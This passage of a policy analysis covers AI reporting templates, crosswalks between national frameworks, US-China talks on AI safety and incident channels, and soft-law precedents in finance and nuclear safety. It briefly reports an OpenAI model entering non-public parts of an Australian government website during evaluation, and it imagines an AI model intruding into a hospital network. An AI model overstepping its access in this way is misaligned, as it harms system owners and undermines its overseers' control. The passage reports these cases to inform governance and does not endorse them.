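| Action | Publicly report information about an AI system | Document risks and communicate about impacts |
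| Content | Accuracy, intended uses, limits, risk assessment and safeguards | Risks and potential impacts |
| Audience | Users, authorities and other interested parties | No specific audience |
| Limit | Must protect intellectual property | None in this provision |

Most people would call this a partial match. A company that sent its business customers a summary of risks might satisfy the American provision but would probably fall short of the Singaporean one, because it had not published anything or stated the system's accuracy. If the crosswalk only listed the two provisions side by side, an official might miss both gaps.

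The label "partial" also doesn't show whether one provision is broader than the other. If one provision contains everything in another and more, a company that meets the broader one also meets the narrower one. If each contains something the other lacks, a company that meets one still has work to do to meet the other. NIST's general guidance on mapping documents therefore distinguishes provisions that are equal, provisions where one contains the other, and provisions that only overlap. A crosswalk for AI should do the same and include a short note on any requirements that the two provisions don't share.

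Rows with the same heading may not cover the same things. Japan's guidelines, for example, treat the ability to explain an AI system's results as part of transparency, while NIST groups transparency with accountability and lists explainability separately. Matching the two transparency entries would therefore leave out part of the Japanese principle. Japan also has principles on education and fair competition, which have no direct counterpart among NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

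### Can two crosswalks replace a third?

Because both crosswalks use NIST's guide, they can be combined to compare Singapore with Japan, but only where the matches are exact. Two provisions that each partly match the same NIST provision may not match each other. Suppose, in an invented example, that Singapore requires companies to publish accuracy and risks, the United States advises them to document risks and name a responsible manager, and Japan advises them to name a manager and train staff. The American provision partly matches each of the other two, but those two have nothing in common.

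Ten governments would need 45 crosswalks to compare every pair of frameworks directly. If they all matched their frameworks to a single reference text, they would need only ten, or nine if the text belonged to one of them. That is much less work, particularly since every revision of a framework can make its crosswalks out of date. Singapore, for example, has extended AI Verify to generative AI since 2023. A reasonable compromise is to use the reference text for a first comparison and check partial matches directly before relying on them.

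Large companies already do some of this matching. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices align with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* examines where the new Hiroshima form overlaps with EU rules and where it differs. The OECD warns that completing its form does not amount to compliance with other frameworks, a caution that applies to any crosswalk.

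A crosswalk compares rules and cannot show what companies did under them. Governments that want to compare test results or incident counts still need some common fields. They could use a crosswalk to find the fields their forms already share, then ask companies only for the missing ones.

### How should a better template work?

Every organisation should answer the same short set of core questions each year, with optional modules for different roles. Bogen and colleagues recommend something similar. A frontier developer could complete a module on weapons and cyberattacks, while a school that uses a chatbot could skip it. The OECD has made good progress on roles, but its change of questions between 2025 and 2026 shows why the core needs to stay fixed. The OECD can cover new subjects in new modules without changing the core questions.

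The template also needs to specify whether each subject is reported by model, as with test results, or by company, as with staff training and the board's responsibilities. The simplest solution is two linked forms, a yearly one for the company and a shorter one for each major model. The EU's documentation form already covers individual models. A developer with many small models would object to filling in a form for each, so governments could require the model form only for frontier models.

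A template should make clear who each part is for. A business customer may want to know a model's limits and how the developer handles data, while a safety institute may need the settings of a test. Bogen and colleagues suggest plain summaries with technical annexes. Governments that exchange sensitive information would also need to label confidential annexes, since the OECD publishes every Hiroshima report in full.

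A template should require evidence beside each claim. If a company states that outsiders tested its model, the next fields should record who they were, when they did it and what they found. The company should attach a copy of any supporting document instead of only linking to it. Another field could show whether a practice is planned, on trial or in use, which would have prevented one of the main problems in the first round.

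Dates matter more than in most industries. OpenAI's report from 15 April 2025 used GPT-4o as its main example of red-teaming, and the next day the company released a newer model, o3. The report was correct, but a reader could easily have applied it to the wrong model. Each entry should give the model version, test date and template version. Companies should also update entries after a major new release or a serious incident, as Bogen and colleagues propose, instead of waiting for the next yearly report.

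The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that a report takes three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can find the information. That seems low for a large company that needs approval from lawyers, engineers and managers. The framework's second version has an optional question about the staff time and money that organisations spend on compliance, and the answers could help the OECD decide which fields to keep. If the aim is to understand the most dangerous models, complete reports from ten leading developers would be more useful than short ones from a hundred organisations that only use their products.

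### Do templates reward good paperwork?

A company with skilled writers can make ordinary safety work look impressive, while a careful company with fewer staff may submit a thin report. Bogen and colleagues found some evidence for this concern. Some small organisations mixed useful answers with promotion, and some large developers wrote at length about their policies but were vague about how they worked in practice. A company could also spend money on its report instead of on testing.

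Supporters can reply that writing things down is useful in itself. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says participants found the process helpful for building skills and coordinating internally. This is plausible, because someone who has to name the person responsible for a risk may discover that no one has been assigned to it. But the evidence is volunteers' own accounts, and a company is unlikely to tell the OECD that the process didn't help.

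More specific questions make empty answers easier to recognise. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores what OpenAI disclosed about its o3 and o4-mini models against fixed indicators. It gave OpenAI zero on the indicator for how the company acquired its training data, although OpenAI had stated that the data came from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers.

If reports are scored, companies will try to write whatever earns points. Participants in the Hiroshima process have already objected to scoring. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft, which helped develop the second version, considers the lack of consistent measurement a major gap. Companies with weak practices may be less keen on measurement, since they have the most to lose from easy comparison with competitors.

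If the OECD collects specific answers and publishes them in downloadable form, researchers and customers can make their own comparisons and argue about the criteria, so the OECD does not have to rank anyone. Researchers and customers will still need independent tests to find out whether a well-documented safeguard works. Testers can at least use a completed template to see which model to examine and what result the company claims.

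## Which subjects can rivals put into a shared framework?

A template's usefulness depends on what information governments are willing to put in it. Allies can share a good deal about how they test AI and what has gone wrong, but the United States and China each have to assume that the other might use the same information to build better weapons, learn secrets or break into a network.

### Four ways cooperation can backfire

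Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- It can make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety techniques also improve performance. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful.
- It can help the rival in particular, if the country that is behind learns more than the country that is ahead.
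- It can expose secrets. Researchers who want to know whether AI could attack a country's power grid may first need to know where the grid is weak.
- It can give one side a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both sides use.

Some subjects carry few of these risks. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

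Bucknall and colleagues considered four kinds of technical work on AI. Writing shared protocols, including safety frameworks and definitions of an AI incident, seemed relatively safe. So did research on verification, which means ways to check claims, such as a developer's claim about how much computation it used to train a model. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations seemed harder, though the study does not advise against them.

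This is encouraging for glossaries and templates, because writing them mostly means recording what both sides already know. But the ratings are based on reasoning and historical examples, and all 22 authors worked at Western institutions, so Chinese experts might give different ratings.

The table extends the same reasoning to seven subjects and combines the first two risks. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate model access or military use themselves.

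| Subject | Could it make dangerous AI more capable? | Could it expose secrets? | Could it help someone do harm? | Suitable for rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | No | No, if the definitions are public | Hardly | Yes |
| Testing methods | Yes, if they bring out hidden abilities | Yes, for hacking and weapons | A little | General methods |
| Test results | A little | Yes, for unreleased models | Yes, if they reveal a weak safeguard | Mainly for released models |
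| Incident notices | No | Some | Yes, if they reveal an unrepaired flaw | Yes, if short |
| Safeguards | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if they show how to get past them | General designs |
| Model access | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Military use | Yes, in technical detail | Yes, in technical detail | Yes, in technical detail | Statements of principle |

### Words, tests and results

Rivals can easily share vocabulary, as the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary suggests. The remaining danger is political. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests, and that China has used a trade rule favouring international standards to hold foreign companies to ones that suit Chinese firms. They consider such misuse an exception. A parallel glossary also limits the risk, since neither side has to adopt the other's wording.

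Whether rivals can share testing methods depends on what the test measures and how much detail they disclose. Advice to estimate uncertainty, or to keep the final test questions separate from those used for tuning, does not help anyone build a weapon. The institutes' network has already published such advice, so Chinese evaluators can read it. Testing a model for bias or invented facts is also fairly safe to discuss, and both countries would benefit from help with languages their own experts do not speak.

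Elicitation is more sensitive because a technique for measuring an ability can become a way to improve it. For example, evaluators found that telling a model to "think step by step" could raise its scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A precise test of weapons knowledge carries a similar risk, because a malicious team could use the score to check whether its own model was improving.

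Test results reveal less about testing methods but more about particular models. If an American official reported that an unreleased model had solved 80% of a set of hacking tasks, Chinese officials would learn how far ahead its developer was. If the official added that the safeguards often failed in Cantonese, an attacker would know to try Cantonese first. Results for a released model are less sensitive, since other people can test it too, but a newly discovered weakness may still need to stay secret until the developer has fixed it.

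Research on verification might eventually let rivals include more subjects. Bucknall and colleagues describe audits that let outsiders check a reported result. If these worked well enough, a government could show that a test had taken place without handing over the model. But a rival that helped design the checking tool could try to build in a way to cheat, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

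### Incidents and safeguards

An incident notice can be useful without much technical detail. "One of our models has entered a hospital network in Guangzhou, and we have stopped it" gives the other government the most urgent information. If the notice also described an unrepaired flaw in the hospital's software, the receiving country's spies could use it to break into every other hospital that used the software. The sender can share those details after someone has fixed the flaw.

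A dishonest government could also misuse notices by ordering a cyberattack and then reporting that an AI agent had escaped. The recipient should therefore treat a notice as a reason to investigate, not as proof of an accident.

Governments can discuss the general design of a safeguard more easily than the details of a finished product. Two governments could agree that operators should be able to shut an AI agent down, but revealing the exact rules of a filter that blocks weapons questions would help people get around it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards for protecting model weights as a promising exception. Each developer would keep its own security measures secret, just as countries use shared cryptographic standards without sharing their keys.

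### Model access and military use

Access to an unreleased model is unsuitable for a framework shared by rivals, because the recipient could study the model's abilities, look for weaknesses, or use it for an attack. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

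According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. They have a point, because a score that nobody else can reproduce is weak evidence. Access is also unequal, since most leading Chinese models have open weights that American evaluators can download without asking, while Chinese evaluators have no equivalent way to examine a closed American model before release. But officials in Washington would probably see a request for access as an attempt to obtain sensitive technology.

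Military use is the least suitable subject for a detailed template. Neither country will describe how its drones choose targets or how often they choose wrongly. But a government can promise to keep a person in charge of certain decisions without explaining how its weapons work, and the two presidents have reportedly made such a promise twice.

### From Geneva to Washington

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither president made this restraint conditional on the other's. The governments negotiated when and how to announce it, but each already thought it was a good idea. The Geneva talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington.

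Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Asia Society noted that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington had issued no similar statement.

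Bessent also said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangement and then spread them around the world. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the United States wanted to exchange ideas or only to promote its own.

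China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and US officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September. Trump then hosted Xi in Washington for two days from 24 September. Xi called for safeguards, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

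By 26 September, China and the US had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue, which the White House expected to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

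### What happened in November?

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his hope that it would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

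Testing practices are a reasonable subject for such an exchange, as long as the officials stick to general methods. They would have little choice on hacking, because the American tests and thresholds are classified.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this very important. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

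- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are different promises. Suppose an automated air-defence gun on a ship shoots down a small drone in two seconds, without anyone approving the shot. This would break the first promise but probably not the second or third, because shooting down one drone is not a major operation. None of the three defines "involved". An officer who approves a week of automated strikes in advance is involved in the operation, but might not know about any particular strike.

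China's published account is more general. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The report does not mention a military agreement or the incident channel. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

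It is also unclear whether the dialogue took place. The presidents discussed AI, so the exchange planned for November may have been their own conversation. Neither Bessent's remarks on CNBC nor the Xinhua report mentions a separate session or any agreed definition, testing method or alert procedure. Trump also used the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting to oppose global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

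### What the incident channel lacks

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not publicly specified which incidents require an alert, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after receiving an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

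A recent case shows why the threshold is hard to set. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The incident was minor in terms of harm, but if the model had entered a Chinese government health system instead, officials in Beijing might well have suspected American espionage.

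A threshold for rivals should therefore cover events that could look like an attack, even if they do little damage. For example, each government could alert the other whenever an AI model from its own country enters an important system in the other country without permission. This rule would leave out most everyday mistakes by AI agents, and it would be clearer than Bessent's "serious incident", which leaves each government to decide what is serious.

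Suppose an American developer discovers such an intrusion at 3 p.m. on a Friday in November, when it is 4 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. Somebody there has to answer, understand the message, know which hospital or ministry to warn, and have the authority to wake a senior official, so a telephone number at a trade ministry would not be enough.

The person who answers also needs instructions on whether the hospital should disconnect its network at once or preserve the evidence first, whether Beijing can ask for the model's activity logs, and how soon Washington should send an update. If neither side has settled these points in advance, a careful Chinese official might cut off the network, refuse to share anything and prepare a response to an attack. Each step would be understandable, but together they could make an accident look like the start of a conflict.

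A first alert could be very short:

1. When the event started and which systems it affected.
2. Whether the model is still running.
3. Whether anyone ordered it to do what it did, as far as the sender knows.
4. What the recipient should do immediately.
5. Who will send the next message, and when.

This would pass the test for safe cooperation, because it describes the event without explaining the flaw behind it. A government could lie in the third answer, but it would then find it harder to use the channel the next time it had a real accident.

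The channel also depends on what each government learns from its own developers. China's reporting deadlines are much shorter than California's, so Beijing could easily learn before Washington that an American model had broken into a Chinese network. The first message through the channel might then be a question from Beijing. Kelly and colleagues want the two governments to get used to talking before the first crisis, and an exercise with an invented incident would be a good way to find such gaps.

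### How ambitious should the talks be?

Writers who support the dialogue disagree mainly about whether either country should accept limits on its AI in return for limits on the other's.

Sheehan calls sharing safety practices without relying on trust "AI safety in parallel". The United States and China would each take precautions that don't depend on the other's, and binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan thinks Americans could also learn from China's system of registering and testing models without copying its controls on speech.

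MacCarthy and Schonander reach a similar conclusion but are stricter about the format. They want technical experts to meet regularly and exchange information, without bargaining or aiming for a treaty "or even shared norms". The first agenda would cover hacking; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure. They accept that red lines might follow once the two sides rebuild some trust. Their rejection of shared norms is a little hard to reconcile with their praise for the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which looks very much like a shared norm.

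MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo, an industry analyst who wants the governments to set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. They wrote in July that this was more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase. The governments have since moved some way towards Triolo's proposal. By the end of September the presidents had agreed on an incident channel, and in November, if Bessent's account is right, they drew something like a red line on military AI. Neither step is worth much yet, because the channel has no public procedure and the red line is vague.

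Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, goes further. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that one goal should be agreements that would probably place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. They object that this would turn the dialogue into an arms-control negotiation. Chinese officials would also notice that only the American constraints are called "modest."

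The best argument for mutual limits concerns precautions that cause long delays. Suppose a safety test delays a new model by two days. Either country might adopt it alone, since an accident would hurt its own people first. But if the test takes three months, a country that adopts it alone gives its rival a three-month advantage, while neither falls behind if both adopt it. Sheehan's approach should therefore work well for precautions that cause little delay and less well for those that slow development. Sheehan admits that it might be insufficient.

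Mutual limits are also difficult, because each country would have to know whether the other was obeying them. This is a good reason to start research on verification now, even for people who think an agreement is years away. Officials could begin with parallel action while scientists work on the tools McGuire's proposal would need, so the two approaches are more compatible than they seem.

In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Jeffrey Prescott blames Washington, Beijing and the AI industry for choosing "ceremony over action" at the summit. The criticism seems somewhat harsh if it refers to the Washington meeting in September, since a dialogue and an incident channel are real, if small, results. It is fairer as a description of what the governments have done with them since.

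Chinese scholars also want different things. Asia Society notes that Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University signed statements with Western scientists calling for red lines on AI. Their position is closer to Triolo's than to MacCarthy and Schonander's. At another unofficial meeting, Chinese and Western academics identified verification as a promising subject for joint research. Dong Ting's concern that defining a risk is a form of power applies directly to Bessent's plan to spread American best practices.

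Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with small exchanges of technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even these. The proposal is modest enough for nearly everyone to accept, including people who hope for much more later.

### Why leave out chips and open models?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and China wants the restrictions lifted. Sheehan rejects offering China better chips in return for more work on safety, because that work takes sustained effort and a government that did it only as a concession would probably do it badly. If chips are all Chinese officials want, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

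MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep the subjects apart, and so does McGuire, although he favours tighter controls. According to them, he argues that a harder line on chips would not prevent cooperation on safety. Events in November gave this view some support. On Monday the 16th the Commerce Department took further steps to limit China's access to chips, including those in overseas data centres, but Trump and Xi still discussed AI risks that Thursday.

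One meeting is not much evidence, however. Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that the disagreements over chips and export controls remained unresolved, and analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new restrictions could test the improvement in relations. If the two countries quarrel over chips next year, a safety dialogue that never covered them has a better chance of continuing. But excluding chips means American negotiators give up one of the few things they could offer.

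Open-weight models are harder to leave out. China's AI companies release most of their models openly, partly so that people at home and abroad will build on them. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to treat any pressure to stop as an attempt to hold back its industry in the name of safety. The United States would also be asking China for restrictions it does not impose itself, and its 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged open models.

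Bessent's stated aim in May was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Anyone can download an open model, so a terrorist group would not need to steal one. Talks that ignored open models altogether would miss the most direct way for such groups to get a powerful model.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a sensible compromise in which rivals discuss how to make open models safer but not whether to release them. Users can remove a developer's safeguards after downloading a model, and nobody has solved this. Experts could compare ways to keep dangerous material out of training data or make safeguards harder to remove. A template could include a section on what a developer tested before releasing the weights. This testing matters more for open models than for closed ones because the developer cannot take the weights back.

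### Who would be in the room?

Even a well-chosen agenda will fail if the participants cannot discuss it. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: the people who know most about testing advanced models often lack the power to make decisions, while those with power lack the knowledge. The table summarises Asia Society's map of the main institutions.

| Task | United States | China |
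|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | No single agency; several research institutes |
| Judging security risks | National Security Agency (NSA) and cyber agencies | Ministries of state security and public security |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | Industry ministry and the state planning commission |
| Talking to foreign governments | State Department; Treasury for this dialogue | Foreign ministry |
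| Political approval | White House | Top party leadership |

On the American side, Bessent has the president's confidence but a small staff and a department with little history in AI. CAISI, the American testing institute, knows far more about frontier models but can't tell a developer what to do. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The NSA has both technical knowledge and influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for an early exchange with China.

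China's foreign ministry can discuss principles but can't direct the agencies that oversee AI companies. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes treat as CAISI's counterpart, is a network of institutions and does not test models. Some of its members do, but one of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist. If CAISI asked to meet the Chinese officials who test frontier models and decide whether they are safe, the Chinese government might not know whom to send.

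Accounts of the Geneva meeting differ on how much this mattered in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander describe an American team of technical experts facing Chinese diplomats and political officials, so the conversation drifted towards trade and politics. Asia Society thinks both teams were short of technical expertise. Both accounts agree that a White House official responsible for technology and a State Department envoy for emerging technology led the American side. These two were specialists in technology policy, but neither job involved testing models, so each description is partly right.

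A similar mismatch could quickly stall the new dialogue. Suppose the Americans send an engineer who wants to compare tests for dangerous biology, and the Chinese send a diplomat who wants to discuss chip restrictions. The engineer has no authority to discuss chips, and the diplomat can't answer questions about the tests. Both report home that the other side was not serious. Rumours in the summer suggested that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of Xi's closest aides. Cai could get decisions made, but he would still need people who understand the models.

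Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the most manageable first subject, since neither the US nor the Chinese government wants knowledge of such weapons to spread. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. Hacking is more urgent but much harder to discuss, because each country spies on the other's networks. The June 2026 executive order focused the main American effort on hacking, so the United States is building much of its new testing capacity in the field where it can share the least with China.

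Asia Society expects a workable arrangement to take at least one to two years. It imagines several connected channels, with experts comparing tests while diplomats and security officials supervise. Who each side sends will be an early sign of whether this is happening. Asia Society will watch for Zeng Yi on the Chinese side, a scientist who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and has served on a United Nations advisory body. The American equivalent would be someone from CAISI who has tested a frontier model, along with someone who can call the White House.

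## Does a non-binding step lead to firmer commitments, or take their place?

Nothing published so far indicates that the American-Chinese incident channel legally obliges either government to use it. Supporters can hope that regular use will lead to firmer commitments, while sceptics can reply that having the channel gives the two governments less reason to negotiate a treaty. Scholars of international law have debated this question for decades, mostly in relation to subjects other than AI.

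### Why states choose soft law

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, define hard law by three features: the obligations are legally binding, they are precise, and a third party such as a court has a role in applying them. Law becomes softer as any of these features weakens. A treaty that only told states to "cooperate on AI safety" would therefore be binding but quite soft.

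Abbott and Snidal argue that states often prefer softer agreements for good reasons. These are easier to agree on because states don't expect to be sued over poor wording. They also restrict states less and let governments act while still unsure of the right rule.

Another argument is that governments can learn from a non-binding text which definitions work, and can easily correct the others. The text can also become a *focal point*, an option that people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. If negotiators need a definition of "AI incident" quickly, they will probably start with one that already exists.

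Critics argue that non-binding agreements can delay binding law, since a minister can tell parliament that the problem is already being handled. They also argue that such agreements can entrench weak standards, because a text that everyone accepts tends to describe what everyone already does. A third objection is that these agreements let governments look active while giving up little.

These effects can occur together. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, treat hard and soft law as alternatives, complements and antagonists. For example, a shared incident form could complement a reporting law, but a government that disliked the law could promote a looser form to undermine it. Governments are more likely to do this when powerful states want different outcomes, as the United States and China often do.

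If a non-binding text leads to binding ones, the later texts should reuse its wording. If it takes their place, proposals for binding rules should stall once it exists. The second effect is much harder to observe, because nobody knows what governments would have done without the non-binding text.

### Finance: from definitions to a form

The Financial Stability Board brings together financial authorities from the G20 countries, including the United States and China, and from a few others. Its decisions are not binding. In November 2018 it published a lexicon of about 50 core terms on cyber security.

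The Financial Stability Board's *Cyber Lexicon* (updated 2023) takes most of its definitions from existing sources, such as ISO and NIST. It leaves out technical terms that might soon go out of date, and general business terms, such as "risk assessment", that regulators already understood. It states that it should not be used to interpret international agreements or private contracts.

For the update, the board considered more than 80 proposed terms and added six, including "phishing" and "ransomware". Some members wanted "cyber incident" to cover only malicious acts, but the board kept accidents in because most financial authorities already used the term that way. A bank whose own engineer damages a payments database by mistake has therefore had a cyber incident. Following the majority is a sensible way to settle a definition among dozens of regulators, but it doesn't work when there are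 only two and they disagree.

The reporting format took longer. A 2021 study by the board suggested using common terms and types of information to bring national reporting rules closer together, according to Finextra's *FSB consults on a common format for reporting of operational incidents* (2024). The board outlined a format in April 2023, consulted the public on a draft in late 2024 and finished in April 2025, almost six and a half years after the lexicon. Work on the format took 18 months of that time.

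The Financial Stability Board's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) has 87 fields, 39 of them optional. They cover who is reporting, what happened, how bad it was, and what caused it. A firm files an initial report, updates it and then closes it, so a regulator can see how final the information is. The format builds on the lexicon and adds three terms, including "operational incident", because many authorities use the same form for a cyberattack and a power cut.

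The board deliberately left out of FIRE the conditions that trigger a report and the deadline for sending one. Authorities can adopt all of FIRE, part of it or none. The board argued that FIRE would be of some use even if no country adopted it, since a bank could fill in one form and convert it into several national ones.

Singapore and the United Kingdom have both used FIRE. Singapore's central bank added key elements of it to its own template, and financial institutions have had to use the new version for reportable incidents since 1 February 2026, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *MAS issues circular on financial institution incident reporting* (2026).

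The British rules came out in March 2026. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Its *Operational resilience* (2026) brings the definition of an operational incident closer to FIRE and replaces three planned reports with one form that firms complete in three phases. The PRA kept its own trigger for reporting, which is an incident that threatens the stability of the British financial sector, the firm's soundness or, for insurers, their policyholders. Some firms had asked for fixed thresholds like the EU's, but the PRA wanted room for judgement because the same failure can hurt one firm much more than another. According to the FCA's *Operational incident and third party reporting* (2026), the rules apply from 18 March 2027, which is more than eight years after the first lexicon.

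So shared wording did pass into binding rules. But financial firms in both countries already had to report incidents, so FIRE changed only how they reported them. The EU's binding rules on digital resilience in finance had already taken effect in January 2025, three months before the board finished FIRE. AI regulators mostly have no existing reporting duty to build on, and a common form is only useful once someone has the power to make developers fill it in.

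### Chernobyl and the notification treaty

The nuclear precedent developed much faster because a disaster happened partway through. In May 1984 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) brought together experts from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to advise neighbouring states on how to warn each other of an accident. Their work led to the IAEA's non-binding *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985).

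Under the guidelines, an event is reportable if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety on the other side. The experts also listed what information to send: the facility, the time and nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather, and any protective measures.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The IAEA received no official notification for two days, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a 1988 General Accounting Office report for the US Congress. The Soviet Union had helped write the guidelines but broke no promise, because the guidelines only suggested what neighbouring states might put in agreements with each other.

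Governments then drafted a treaty in less than four weeks. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) entered into force on 27 October, six months and a day after the explosion.

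Much of the treaty's text already existed in the earlier guidelines. The treaty's threshold is a release that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state, which is almost exactly the threshold in the guidelines. The list of information to send is also very similar. The General Accounting Office records that most IAEA members saw a need to make the guidelines binding. This is a very clear example of a focal point, although without Chernobyl the guidelines might have stayed non-binding for a long time.

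The treaty requires contact points that are available at all times, but it leaves out four useful precautions that the 1985 experts had recommended: frequent tests of the communication channels, joint exercises, an agreed language for emergencies and a way to verify that a message is genuine. The American and Chinese officials who run the AI incident channel could adopt all four without negotiating a treaty.

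The legal duty also has gaps. A state can opt out of the treaty's procedures for arbitration and court rulings. States can choose whether to report accidents outside the treaty's list of facilities and activities, because nuclear-armed states did not want to reveal minor accidents with weapons.

The threshold may be the largest gap. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said the authorities had failed to understand the scale of the accident or to realise that contamination would cross the border. If that was true, the treaty might not have produced an earlier warning, because the duty depends on expecting the material to spread abroad. Several governments raised this objection at the time. An AI developer that did not realise its model had reached a foreign network would be in a similar position.

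The IAEA's voluntary safety standards had a different history. By 1986 the agency had issued 60 codes and guides on subjects such as reactor design. In a 1983 survey, only nine countries said they had endorsed the standards or used them as requirements. Another 19 used them for information or training, and two did not use them.

After Chernobyl, some experts proposed turning part of these standards into binding minimum rules. The United States resisted, partly to avoid settling on the "lowest common denominator". Critics usually make that complaint about soft law, but it can also apply to binding rules, probably because the weakness comes from needing everyone's agreement. A binding convention on nuclear safety followed in 1994, with general duties and no international inspectors.

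### Fukushima's changing rating

The nuclear field also has a voluntary severity scale, but it came after the treaty. Experts at the IAEA developed the seven-level International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) in 1989, according to *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (Merrifield, 2011). Events at each level are roughly ten times as severe as those at the level below.

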